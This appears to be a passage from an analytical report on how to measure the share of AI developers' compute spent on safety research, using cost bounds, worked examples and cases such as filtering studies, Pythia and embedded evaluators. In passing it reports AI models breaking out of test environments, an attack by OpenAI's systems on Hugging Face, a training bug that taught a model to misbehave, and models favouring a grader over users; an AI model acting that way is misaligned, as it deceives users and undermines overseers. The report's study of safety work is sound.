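The range is more useful for following a developer over time. Here is what happens to it if the developer doubles either the run or the compute that only safety research uses, compared with the single figure from an equal split:

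| Change | Floor | Ceiling | Equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 78.4% | 42.4% |
| Run doubled | 3.8% | 87.4% | 45.6% |
| Safety research's own compute doubled | 12.2% | 79.7% | 45.9% |

The equal split rises by about the same amount whether the product or the safety program grows, so a reader couldn't tell which had happened. They could easily tell from the range, because a bigger run pushes its two ends apart, while more safety work raises both. Most of this information comes from the floor, however, so the floor is a good choice for someone who wants to follow a single series.

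Comparing developers requires some care, because wide ranges usually overlap. The second and third rows could belong to two different companies, and their ranges have most of their values in common. It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody can rank them. The overlap includes cases in which one company counts the whole run as safety research and the other counts none of it. If both count the same fraction λ of their runs, their shares are

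(90 + 2,000λ) / 2,390 and (180 + 1,000λ) / 1,480.

The company with more safety work has the larger share when λ is below about 0.52, and the company with the larger run has the larger share when λ is above that. The ranking therefore depends on the rule, but a reader can see where it changes. If two companies have identical runs and do the same amount of capability work, the one that devotes more compute of its own to safety research has the larger share at every value of λ.

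The range is less helpful when a law requires a minimum share. It determines whether the requirement is met only if the minimum is below the floor or above the ceiling. If the minimum falls between them, the law has to specify how much of the run counts, as Congress did when it told the postal regulator to set an appropriate share, or apply the minimum to the floor alone.

Publishing the ceiling also means a developer could mislead the public with a true statement, such as that safety research accounts for "up to 78 percent" of its compute. Readers may also mistake the range for a statistical margin of error and assume that the true share is probably near the middle, when there is no true share to estimate.

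## Would the run have happened without the safety work?

The low end of the range, 90 units in the worked example, rests on the assumption that capability work would have needed the same 1,000-unit run without safety research. If a smaller or older model would have been enough for capability work, safety research added the extra cost of the larger run, and the low end should include it.

### Three ways to take the safety work away

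People who ask what would have happened "without the safety work" can mean quite different things. Suppose that 8 of the run's 1,000 units went on filtering dangerous text out of the training data, and that the developer did this only for safety. An auditor could compare what happened with any of these alternatives:

| Imagined alternative | Compute saved | Share of the 1,390 units |
|---|---|---|
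| The same run without the changes made for safety | 8 | 0.6% |
| The same developer without its safety teams | 98 | 7.1% |
| No such company | 1,390 | 100% |

Imagining the run without the filter shows only how much that one decision cost. That helps a manager decide whether to filter the next run, but it leaves out nearly everything the safety teams do. Imagining the run without the safety teams shows the combined cost of the filter, their tools and their experiments. Calculating Faulhaber's floor requires this second comparison, because it removes one whole category of work and leaves the rest unchanged.

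The comparison with no company at all comes up because some developers say they exist for the sake of safety. Anthropic might never have trained a model if its founders had not wanted to do safety research on frontier models. But without Anthropic there would also be no Claude for customers and no capability work, so the 1,390 units are the added cost of everything the company does. A floor of 1,390 for safety research would be above the ceiling of 1,090.

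A safety-minded company's own accounts can't show whether it increases the compute that the whole industry uses. If the company had never existed, its rivals would have served some of its customers, so the industry would have saved less than 1,390 units. But the company may also have spurred its rivals to use more compute. According to the newsletter writer thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic concedes in its August 2026 Risk Report that other developers train models on Claude's output and use Claude in their own AI development, that its research spreads, and that its success attracts investment to the field.

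If rivals would have made up 60 percent of the missing compute, the industry would have saved 556 units. If the company's example had also led rivals to use 1,000 more units than they otherwise would have, the saving would have been 1,556 units. Both figures measure the company's effect on the industry, not how much of its own compute went to safety research.

The Risk Report also lists benefits of Anthropic's position at the frontier, such as the safeguards it has built and the information it publishes, and concludes that the company's continued development of AI passes a cost-benefit test. As thezvi remarks, Anthropic can hardly be objective about that. Even if the conclusion is right, it only tells us whether the company should keep training models, not how to divide the cost of training one.

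### Why motives don't change the floor

The floor depends on what a developer would save by closing its safety team, whatever its reasons for the run. Suppose two developers each train a 1,000-unit model, and one says it did so for safety research while the other says it did so for its customers. If both would have trained the same model for customers anyway, they would save equal amounts, so their floors are the same.

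Conversely, a developer that cares only about profit might enlarge its run by 50 units because its alignment team asked for it. Its floor would then be 140 units, even if it never mentioned safety in public. When a run also brings in revenue, statements such as Anthropic's *Core views* are therefore fairly weak evidence of what a company might have done without the safety work.

A developer might argue that the run depended on safety work because it couldn't use or sell the model otherwise. This argument has some merit. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put its largest planned frontier run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller training jobs. According to thezvi, this was a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned.

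But this kind of dependence lowers the floor for safety research, because a purely commercial developer would also pay for any alignment work that capability work can't go ahead without. In the worked example, suppose nobody could use the model until the alignment team had finished its 20 units of experiments, which also need the 30 units of common tools. Capability work alone would then cost 1,350 units instead of 1,300, and the floor for safety research would fall from 90 to 40, which covers only interpretability's own experiments.

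Joshua Saxe, a commentator thezvi quotes, responded to OpenAI's pause by calling the company a "rational microeconomic actor pursuing its self interest". Models that break out of their test environments are a legal and security risk for the company that trains them. If Saxe is right, some of OpenAI's alignment work, even if it does a lot of good, is an ordinary cost of making a product.

### Sunk costs and steady demand

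Nobody can recover the cost of a finished run, so the bounds have to be calculated as of an earlier date. There may be several such dates, because a developer commits to chips before it decides how to use them. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of filtering, is a small example. Its team did all its pretraining under a compute contract worth $476,000. It trained its models only until they correctly answered half the questions on a public biology test, then used the rest of the compute budget for filtering experiments. Before signing the contract, the team could have saved money by planning fewer models. Afterwards, dropping a model would have freed chips for other experiments but probably not reduced the bill.

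Short-run incremental cost treats the developer's stock of chips as fixed, whereas long-run incremental cost allows it to change, so the two can differ greatly. Suppose the developer buys chips in clusters that each supply 500 units a year. Capability work, including the run, needs 1,300 units and safety research needs 90. The developer needs three clusters with or without safety research, so closing the safety teams would save little more than electricity. If capability work grew to 1,450 units, safety research would bring the total to 1,540 and the developer would need a fourth cluster. Safety research would then seem to add 500 units of capacity, more than five times what it uses.

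Looking at several years resolves this. Suppose capability work grows by 300 units a year while safety research stays at 90. Safety research makes the developer buy each new cluster 90/300, or 0.3, years earlier than it otherwise would. The developer needs a new cluster every 500/300, or about 1.67, years. The extra capacity that safety research causes, averaged over time, is therefore

500 × 0.3 / 1.67 = 90 units.

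At any moment the extra capacity is either 0 or 500, but in the long run it equals the amount safety research uses. An auditor who looked only at the short run could conclude that a permanent safety program costs almost nothing.

Under this argument, the floor includes the cost of chips for safety experiments but not the pretraining run, because a bigger stock of chips for experiments doesn't require a bigger model. Looking across several years still matters for pretraining, because safety research might have no effect on this year's run but lead the developer to train one additional model over five years. An auditor who examined each run separately would miss that.

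Safety teams' demand for chips could also grow quickly as AI systems take over more of the research. Anthropic had Claude look for ways to reduce deceptive behavior in Gemma-2-2B, the smallest of the Gemma 2 models. In one run Claude made more than 150 attempts and closed 82 percent of the gap to a perfect safety score. Six experienced safety researchers working under the same rules closed 20 percent on average. If software can propose experiments this fast, staff size no longer limits how much compute a safety team can put to good use, and the team could need enough to affect chip orders. But this experiment added nothing to Anthropic's pretraining costs, because Google had already trained the model.

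### When chips are scarce

A developer that can't get more chips has to take compute for safety research from other uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in August 2026 that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, in remarks thezvi quotes. When the supply of chips is fixed, such a shift doesn't change the total amount of compute. If the safety teams closed, capability researchers or customers would use their chips instead.

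The cost of the safety research is the work that other teams could have done with those chips, which economists call its opportunity cost. Comparing the developer's total compute before and after the closure would make this cost look like zero. The total is unchanged because capability work has grown in the meantime, so the comparison doesn't hold the other work constant.

The opportunity cost in dollars can be much higher than the price of the chips. Suppose a developer pays $2 for a chip-hour and could earn $5 by using it to serve customers. A safety experiment that takes a million chip-hours would be recorded as a $2 million expense, but the developer would give up $5 million in sales to run it.

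If every chip-hour has the same value in its best alternative use, safety research's share of the total stays the same, but it falls if safety teams mostly get the less valuable hours. Suppose they run their experiments at night, when customer demand is low and a chip-hour is worth only $1, while the developer's other hours are worth $5. The 90 units of safety research would then be 6.5 percent of the developer's compute by quantity but 90 / (90 + 5 × 1,300), or 1.4 percent, by value. A developer could honestly publish either figure if it explained which one it was.

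Delay is another opportunity cost, but it may not appear in compute logs. The Next Web reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems. OpenAI may have used the chips for other work during that time. If 10,500 chips, the number Reflection AI used to train Beam, had stood idle for two weeks, the loss would have been about 3.5 million chip-hours. That loss would be attributable to better security, and counting it as research would reward a developer for leaving chips unused. The Next Web also reports OpenAI's estimate that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. That additional compute should likewise be counted as part of a safeguard, not as safety research.

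### Models trained for safety research

Safety research clearly causes a pretraining run when nobody would have wanted the model for anything else, as with the models in *Deep Ignorance*. The team, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model trained without certain biology texts would be harder to turn to dangerous uses. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied how strictly they filtered the text. They did not try to make the models competitive with others of that size.

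The team's filter began with a list of 6,178 terms. About 92 percent of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept. The strictest version of the filter discarded all the others. In a milder version, a small language model checked the others and removed only those that seemed to contain the unwanted knowledge.

Filtering reduced accuracy from 43 percent to about 35 percent on test questions that a model can't easily answer by spotting patterns in the choices, where guessing would give 25 percent. It did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge. The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

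One full training run took about 15,600 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. The team released four models from the end of the main pretraining stage and six that also went through a shorter final stage with various filters. If the six started from those four, the whole set took about 65,000 chip-hours, or 1.3 × 10²³ operations. All of this compute counts toward the lower bound for safety research, including the compute for the unfiltered model, which the team needed for comparison.

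A developer that only adopts the filter adds far less. Building the most compute-intensive version and running it over the training text took about 0.2 percent of the operations that the team used to train the set. About 70 percent of that went into building the filter, which a developer would need to do only once. Applying it to the text added about 0.25 percent to a single training run. The percentage would be lower for a larger model, because the filter does the same amount of work per token whatever the model's size. On Beam it would add roughly 0.1 percent.

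The filtering's share is much larger when measured in chip-hours. It took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is 18 percent of the chip-hours for a full training run. The chips did very little arithmetic during that time, presumably because much of the job was searching for words, which ordinary processors can do. Under the chip-hour logs that Dean and Larsen propose, a filter that adds under 1 percent to the operations could therefore add 18 percent to the compute. Chip-hours are the better guide to opportunity cost, since nobody else could use the chips in the meantime. But a developer filtering text for a large run would have good reason to do the word search on cheaper machines first, so 18 percent is probably more than an efficient developer would need.

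Filtering can even make a run smaller. The strict filter removed 8.4 percent of the pretraining documents, so a developer that trained once on the rest would use less compute. The team kept the number of training tokens the same for every model by repeating some of the remaining text.

The 2026 experiments on when to introduce safety measures also required new pretraining, but much alignment research starts from a model that is already pretrained. The blog ice-ice-bear (2026) summarizes such a study by Anthropic, which trained several versions of a small Haiku-class model on different alignment data. It then put them through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness to see whether the effects of that data would survive. The better-aligned versions kept their lead on all three measures. The full cost of the additional training for each version should count as safety research. Nothing in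 the study justifies also counting the pretraining of the original Haiku model, which Anthropic could sell in any case.

### The restart of Mythos training

Developers sometimes have to repeat training because a model's alignment has gone wrong. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, in a passage that thezvi quotes, describes how this happened with the model behind Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared a dataset in which the model appeared to have misbehaved, to teach it to report what it had done. A bug gave the misbehavior the same weight in training as the reporting, so the model also learned to misbehave.

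At that stage the model continued harmful text presented as its own words about twice as often as an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had at a comparable point. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, but Anthropic still restarted training from a point before the faulty dataset was introduced. Developers normally use conversations of this kind after pretraining, so the restart probably repeated none of the pretraining run.

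It is hard to say whether safety research caused the repeated training. A developer without safety teams might never have made a dataset that teaches a model to report its own misbehavior, so it would have avoided both the bug and the restart. On a literal reading of the test, the repeated training is therefore an added cost of safety research. Under the efficient-operator standard from telephone regulation, it is not, because an efficient developer would have built the dataset correctly the first time.

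The second answer seems better, because otherwise a developer could increase its safety share by making mistakes. A commercial developer would also want to repair a model that was so easy to lead astray. thezvi argues that restarting should be the obvious response to such an error, and objects to Anthropic's description of it as "an abundance of caution". If developers came to see restarting as the obvious response, the repeated training would be a normal cost of making any model, like recovering from a hardware failure.

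### What would settle the matter for one developer

The proposal managers approved before the run would probably compare several run sizes and estimate what each would bring in. An auditor could check whether managers changed the size, number or timing of runs because of safety research. Later requests from safety staff would show what they added to a run that was already going ahead.

Even a small effect on the size of the run could matter more than everything the safety teams log themselves. Suppose the papers showed that capability researchers had asked for a 900-unit run, and that managers raised it to 1,000 so that the alignment team could study a more capable model. The floor for safety research would rise from 90 units to 190, or 13.7 percent of the total. The floor would reach 10 percent if safety research had enlarged the run by only 49 units. An auditor would want to see the rejected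 options as well as the final plan, because a statement that safety was "a factor" would barely narrow the possible values of the floor.

Forecasts of the model's value also matter, because the cost formulas assume that capability work is worth its full stand-alone cost. Suppose managers expected capability work to be worth only 1,200 units, although it would cost 1,300 by itself. Without safety research, they would have had no reason to approve the run. Capability work could then bear at most 1,200 of the 1,390 units, and safety research would have to bear at least 190. The dam builders applied the same limit when they capped each purpose's charge at its benefits. If the forecast was above 1,300, as it may well have been for a model with millions of paying users, the cap has no effect and the floor stays at 90.

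Revenue forecasts are less useful for models that a developer doesn't intend to sell. According to thezvi, the Risk Report describes a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic plans to use only internally. It scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well a model can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic can't say that it would have trained this model for customers anyway. It might well have done so to speed up capability research, and an auditor would need to check whether that reason alone was enough to justify the run.

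Other companies provide some indirect evidence. Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, a remark thezvi recounts with disbelief. xAI still trains large models, which suggests that competition for customers is enough to motivate such runs. This doesn't show that Anthropic or OpenAI would have chosen runs of exactly the same size without their safety teams. A better test would be a developer that sharply cut its safety program between two runs while its revenue forecasts and access to chips stayed about the same. If the plan for the second run didn't change, there would be little reason to count any of that run toward the floor.

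## What safety research would cost on its own

To find the ceiling, an auditor has to imagine instead that the capability business closes and the safety researchers stay, still needing a model to study. The worked example has mostly assumed that they would train one as large as the developer's, which gives the ceiling of 1,090 units. But a laboratory with nothing to sell would probably look for something cheaper first.

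### Four ways to get a model

The laboratory could train an equal model, train a smaller one, download an open-weight model, or work on a model that another developer lets it use. Let *m* be the cost of the cheapest model on which it could do the same research. Then

ceiling of safety research = 90 + m,

floor of capability work = 1,390 − (90 + m) = 1,300 − m.

Suppose a smaller model costs 100 units, and working inside another company costs 20 units in secure hardware and duplicated tools. All figures in this example are invented. The last column gives safety research's Shapley value, which evenly splits the part of the run's cost that both categories would have incurred separately.

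| Route | Cost of the model | Ceiling for safety research | Floor for capability work | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train an equal model | 1,000 | 1,090 (78.4%) | 300 | 590 (42.4%) |
| Train a smaller model | 100 | 190 (13.7%) | 1,200 | 140 (10.1%) |
| Work on another developer's model | 20 | 110 (7.9%) | 1,280 | 100 (7.2%) |
| Download free weights | 0 | 90 (6.5%) | 1,300 | 90 (6.5%) |

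The lower bound on safety research's share is 90 units in every row. If a smaller model would be enough for the safety research, capability work must account for at least 900 units of the shared run in addition to its own 300, because the safety researchers could have done their work without that part of the run.

If the weights are free, the floor equals the ceiling, and the whole cost of the run is assigned to capability work. People who disagree about fairness would then have to agree on 90 units. If the law set a minimum of 10 percent, the developer would fall short under any valid rule. With the smaller model, it could comply, but only by counting at least 49 of the 100 units as safety research.

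So a dispute about how to divide 1,000 units can become one about whether a cheaper model is good enough. Some evidence exists on each route.

### Models trained for research

In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of language models purely so that people could study how models learn. The project came from EleutherAI, later one of the groups behind *Deep Ignorance*. The models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained each size twice, once on a public text collection and once on the same collection with near-duplicates removed. Each training run used about 300 billion tokens in a known order, and the team published 154 snapshots, or checkpoints, from each run.

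Training one Pythia model of each of the eight sizes took 136,070 chip-hours in total on Nvidia A100s. The largest model took 72,300 of those, more than half. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the eight models took about 4.5 × 10²² operations. That is less than the tools in Gemma Scope took, and about 1.3 percent of the pretraining compute for Reflection AI's Beam. If the 1,000-unit run in the example were the size of Beam's, a set like Pythia would cost about 13 units, and the ceiling would be 103 units, or 7.4 percent.

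For some questions these small models are better than a frontier model. Biderman and colleagues found that a passage's position in the training text made no difference to how likely a model was to memorize it, which they could establish only because they knew the order of the text. They also went back to earlier checkpoints and repeated the last 7 or 21 percent of training with most of the pronouns changed to feminine ones. This reduced gender bias on a targeted test. Repeating the last 7 percent of the largest run would take about 5,100 chip-hours, compared with 72,300 for starting again. Outside researchers can't do either experiment on a commercial model whose developer keeps the training text and checkpoints private.

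### Downloading a model

The free route is useful only if the free models are good. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before each major open-weight model's release a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1.

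By December 3 the gap for Kimi had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed. The 64-day gap matters more for the ceiling because it measures how long a laboratory would have had to wait for a free model as good as the closed one. Other well-known releases fall in the same range, with gaps of 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The gaps have not narrowed steadily.

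An accountant can treat a wait of two to six months as a cost. If the developer would give up 60 units of compute to get its safety results that much sooner, the free route costs 60 units. The ceiling is then 150 units, or 10.8 percent. A long project loses less from the wait, because the model it studies will be out of date by the end anyway.

Raschka measures the gap by benchmark scores, and he points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A safety team inside a company could have started work on such a model before any public model matched it. The gap may also be wider for research that depends on how the model was pretrained. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model uses the same base as Kimi K3 and differs mainly in its post-training. Before releasing the weights, Moonshot also reduced the model's ability to write working exploits,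 which are code that takes advantage of security flaws. That was a sensible precaution, but it makes Kimi a poor substitute in research on how capable hacking models behave.

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up about 5.6 terabytes, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a Chinese news report on the release. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so researchers would need 70 of them just to hold the model. Compressing each parameter to four bits reduces this to 18 chips, but it also changes the numbers that interpretability researchers want to examine. These hardware needs don't raise the ceiling much, because the laboratory would need similar hardware for an equal model of its own. But they do make the free download of little use to a small group without a cluster.

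### Working on another developer's model

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly accessed a company's models through an API. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had API access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw written-out reasoning. That is enough for testing behavior but not for most interpretability work, because the parameters and activations stay on the company's machines.

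Outside organizations gained deeper access in the autumn. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, will receive selected unreleased models, checkpoints and training data, along with compute for its own tests. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyze models' internals to monitor and debug training runs.

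The visitors pay little or nothing for the model. Transluce, the fourth organization, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it accepts no payment and that OpenAI covers its compute. This doesn't lower the ceiling below 90 units, because the experiments still use OpenAI's chips, and a stand-alone cost includes those chips no matter who pays for them.

The visitors' access to the model is limited. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, OpenAI decides on every request for further access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, said that only two of the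 four organizations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Even generous access may not lead to a result that others can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, which is what an evaluator most needs to do. But a researcher who wants colleagues to check and extend a finding needs to publish the evidence too.

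*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff who do similar work. On those terms, this route would nearly replace an in-house safety team's access to a model. Current agreements let a few people answer questions that the host has approved. This is good evidence that assessors can do some alignment assessments without a training run of their own, but it does little to show that a whole research program could rely on such agreements.

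### Whether the substitutes give the same research

A cheaper model lowers the ceiling only if researchers learn the same things from it. Pythia allows a direct check for one effect. Language models tend to do arithmetic better with numbers that appear often in their training text, and Biderman and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. On multiplication problems, with four worked examples in the prompt, the gaps at the end of training were:

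| Parameters | Gap in accuracy (percentage points) | Chip-hours for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 8.6 | 1,030 |
| 1 billion | 12.8 | 4,830 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.0 | 14,240 |
| 12 billion | 75.6 | 72,300 |

A laboratory that saved money by stopping at 1 billion parameters would have concluded that the effect was minor. Stopping at 2.8 billion would have given it roughly the right answer for a fifth of the cost of the largest model. The timing also matters, because the gap in the 12-billion-parameter model was only 13.2 points at an early checkpoint and kept growing for most of the run.

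This supports Anthropic's argument that some things appear only in larger models, but it also suggests that those models needn't be the largest. The size required will differ from one question to the next, and arithmetic is very different from deception. Researchers also can't use Pythia to test whether a finding holds for models from different companies, since all its models share one design. They would have to repeat the experiment on, say, Gemma, Kimi and Claude.

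Tools transfer between models less easily than findings do. An autoencoder trained on Gemma takes as input lists of numbers whose length and meaning are specific to Gemma, so researchers can't simply attach it to Claude. Autoencoders needed further training even to move between the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3. A laboratory studying a substitute model can hope to learn general facts and better methods, but it would have to rebuild the tools for each new model.

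Anthropic has frontier models, yet it ran the alignment experiments described earlier on small ones, Gemma-2-2B and a Haiku-class model. This is indirect evidence that researchers can learn something about large models from small ones. But small models are also convenient for screening. A team can try 150 ideas on a small model and then check the best few on the large model it cares about, so it still needs the large model for the final check.

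If even one safety experiment needs a model equal to the developer's own, the stand-alone ceiling still includes the full cost of training that model. Suppose 60 of safety research's 90 units, including the common tools, could move to a free model, while the other 30 need the large one. The stand-alone cost of all the safety research is still 1,090 units, because the laboratory would have to train the large model for those 30 units alone.

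The group test also applies to parts of safety research. The work that doesn't need the developer's own model has a floor and a ceiling of 60 units, so it bears none of the training run's cost. Only the other 30 units of work can bear any of that cost, and their ceiling is 1,030. The dam builders' cap on benefits narrows the range further. If the developer values those 30 units of work at 200 units, they should bear at most 200, and safety research as a whole at most 260, or 18.7 percent. An auditor would therefore want a list of the projects that needed the developer's own model, with a reason for each.

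Some of the reasons would be good. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents like the attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Anyone investigating it needs OpenAI's own intermediate models and records, because an equally capable model trained by another laboratory would have a different history.

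Research of this kind doesn't fit the stand-alone test very well. If OpenAI had no capability business, it would not have had such systems, and there would have been no attack to investigate. The investigation is more like alignment work that a product needs, so it gives little support for charging the cost of the training run to safety research.

Other questions about training are more general. Apollo Research and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that models can increasingly favor what the grader prefers over what users ask for as reinforcement learning goes on. Seeing this requires checkpoints saved during training, but a safety laboratory could make its own by downloading an open-weight model and continuing to train it, much as Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3. That could take a lot of post-training compute, but it wouldn't require a new pretraining run.

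### Who paid for the free weights

Whether it is misleading to enter the cost of training Kimi as zero depends on whose costs the auditor is examining. It may seem misleading because Moonshot had to train the model before anyone could download it.

For a single company's accounts, zero is the right cost for a model it can download free. The hypothetical railroad in an American rate case buys its locomotives at the going price and doesn't have to build a locomotive factory, because an efficient entrant takes the rest of the world as it is. The comparison is imperfect, because the price of a locomotive normally covers the cost of making it, while a free download covers none of the model's cost. Moonshot has to recover that cost some other way. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* suggests that giving the weights away could spread the model far beyond Moonshot's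 own computers and help it compete with American companies.

That makes the ceiling depend on another company's business strategy. If Moonshot charged the equivalent of 50 units for the weights, the ceiling in the example would rise from 90 to 140 units, or 10.1 percent, even though the developer had changed nothing. If Moonshot stopped publishing weights, the laboratory might have to use a model like Ergo and accept a longer wait. The auditor should count only the free models that the developer could reasonably have expected before the run, not one that appeared by surprise six months later.

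Moonshot can't apply this argument to its own weights. Without its capability business, Kimi wouldn't exist, so its safety researchers would need another developer's model.

The same applies to the industry as a whole. Suppose there are ten developers, each identical to the one in the example, and nobody else releases open-weight models. Together they use 13,900 units, of which 900 are safety research's own. If all capability work stopped everywhere, nobody would release weights and the safety researchers would have to train a model themselves, but they could all share one. Their joint stand-alone cost is therefore 1,900 units, or 13.7 percent of the total. Adding up ten separate ceilings of 1,090 would give 10,900, nearly six times the joint cost.

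A claim about how one company uses its compute should therefore use the company's own boundary, within which free weights can lower the ceiling to the floor. A claim about the share of compute that "the AI industry" devotes to safety should use the wider boundary, within which there is still at least one run to divide. The industry's ceiling is still low in this example because nine of the ten runs are duplicates for the researchers' purposes. It would be higher if the developers' models differed in ways the researchers needed to study.

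### The cost of finding the recipe

The 1,000 units for the route with the equal model don't include the experiments that come before a large run. A developer needs these to find out which design, mixture of text and settings work, and a laboratory starting from nothing would need them too.

If 200 of the 300 units of capability work in the example were experiments that found the recipe for this run, safety research alone would cost 1,000 + 200 + 90 = 1,290 units, or 92.8 percent of the total. The floor for capability work would fall from 300 to 100. The experiments would also be a shared cost, and splitting the shared costs equally would charge safety research 690 units.

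In practice the experiments may cost more than the run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final runs took between about 10 and 23 percent of research and development compute spending at three companies. The rest includes basic research, synthetic data and models that were never released, so only some of it went on finding recipes. If the developer in the example had used another 4,000 units on experiments to find the recipe, the total would be 5,390. The ceiling would then be 1,090 units, or 20.2 percent of the total, for a laboratory that could start with the recipe, and 5,090 units, or 94.4 percent, for one that had to find it again.

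An efficient laboratory would use published results instead of repeating the work behind them. Biderman and colleagues took most of Pythia's design and settings from OpenAI's published description of GPT-3, but they still trained the whole family a second time because they decided the settings in a preliminary version weren't uniform enough. They put the total at 544,280 chip-hours, twice what the two released sets of models needed. This total is just four times the figure for one set, so it probably understates the first round, which ran on slower code.

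Recipes for frontier models are less public than GPT-3's was, but Denain and Wu note that companies can still learn about them from publications, rumors, training on the output of leading models, and analysis of how those models behave. Knowing that something is possible also saves effort. If followers need fewer experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. The share at MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, fits this prediction, at 22.6 percent compared with 9.6 percent at OpenAI. But MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a video model, and could be as low as 12.2 percent without its video models. The share at Z.ai, another Chinese company, was 12.3 percent, which fits less well. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

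The newsletter Interconnects notes, in discussing Kimi K3, that Moonshot is keeping up with Anthropic and OpenAI with far fewer resources. This suggests that a late starter can build an equally good model for less than the leader paid, though the saving might come from cheaper runs as much as from fewer experiments. The boundary problem also arises again here, because a follower that learns from the leaders' models relies on their capability work.

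The consistent treatment is to assume the hypothetical laboratory has whatever was public before the run, and to count only the cost of finding out the rest. The ceiling then falls as knowledge spreads. But a developer could raise its own ceiling by publishing less, because a separate laboratory would have more to rediscover. An auditor should be reluctant to reward that secrecy. In any case, a laboratory facing thousands of units of experiments would have even more reason to download Kimi and wait for the next release.

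## What the bounds say about published safety shares

The run in the worked example takes 72 percent of the developer's compute, which is the main reason the example's range is so wide. Real companies seem to spend far less of their research compute on final runs and far more on surrounding experiments. No company has published both bounds, but the public figures for Anthropic and OpenAI are enough to estimate them roughly.

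### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 percent of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) says Anthropic considers this estimate conservative. Anthropic left out work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the compute for safety classifiers, which screen conversations for misuse.

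The 6 percent leaves out dual-purpose work, so it is probably at or below the floor. If that work took another 4 percent of research compute, and half of it would not have happened without the safety teams, the floor would be 8 percent. The classifiers are a weaker reason to raise the figure. A company that sells a model needs some protection against misuse whether or not it does safety research, and screening customers' conversations is part of serving them, so it doesn't count as research compute.

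Press reports disagree about what another of Anthropic's figures, 12 percent, measures. IT之家 reports that safety research took about 12 percent of the compute for AI-driven research, meaning research that AI systems largely carry out themselves. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead reports that AI-driven research took about 12 percent of all research compute, which would mean the figure isn't a safety share.

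The second reading seems more likely. EconoTimes also reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a company considering such a limit would first want to know what that share is. Either way, the 6 percent figure is safer to use because the two outlets agree on it.

But a share measured over one week can differ from the annual share. Suppose the safety teams get 6 percent of research compute in an ordinary week but only 3 percent in the 20 weeks of the year when a big run takes up half the chips. Their annual share is then 4.8 percent, but a company that chose a quiet week could publish 6 percent even if its logs were accurate. The bounds also require a period that includes the whole run, since an accountant who looks at one week in July would treat a run that finished in June as a sunk cost.

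The 6 percent is a share of research compute, so safety research's share of all compute, including what customers use, is smaller. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that paying customers used at most 27 to 38 percent of its compute spending. If nearly all the rest went to research, safety research had about 4 percent of the total. Gan's model starts with 5 percent of all compute for safety research and 50 percent for capability research. Safety research is then 9 percent of the two combined, 1.5 times the share Anthropic reported.

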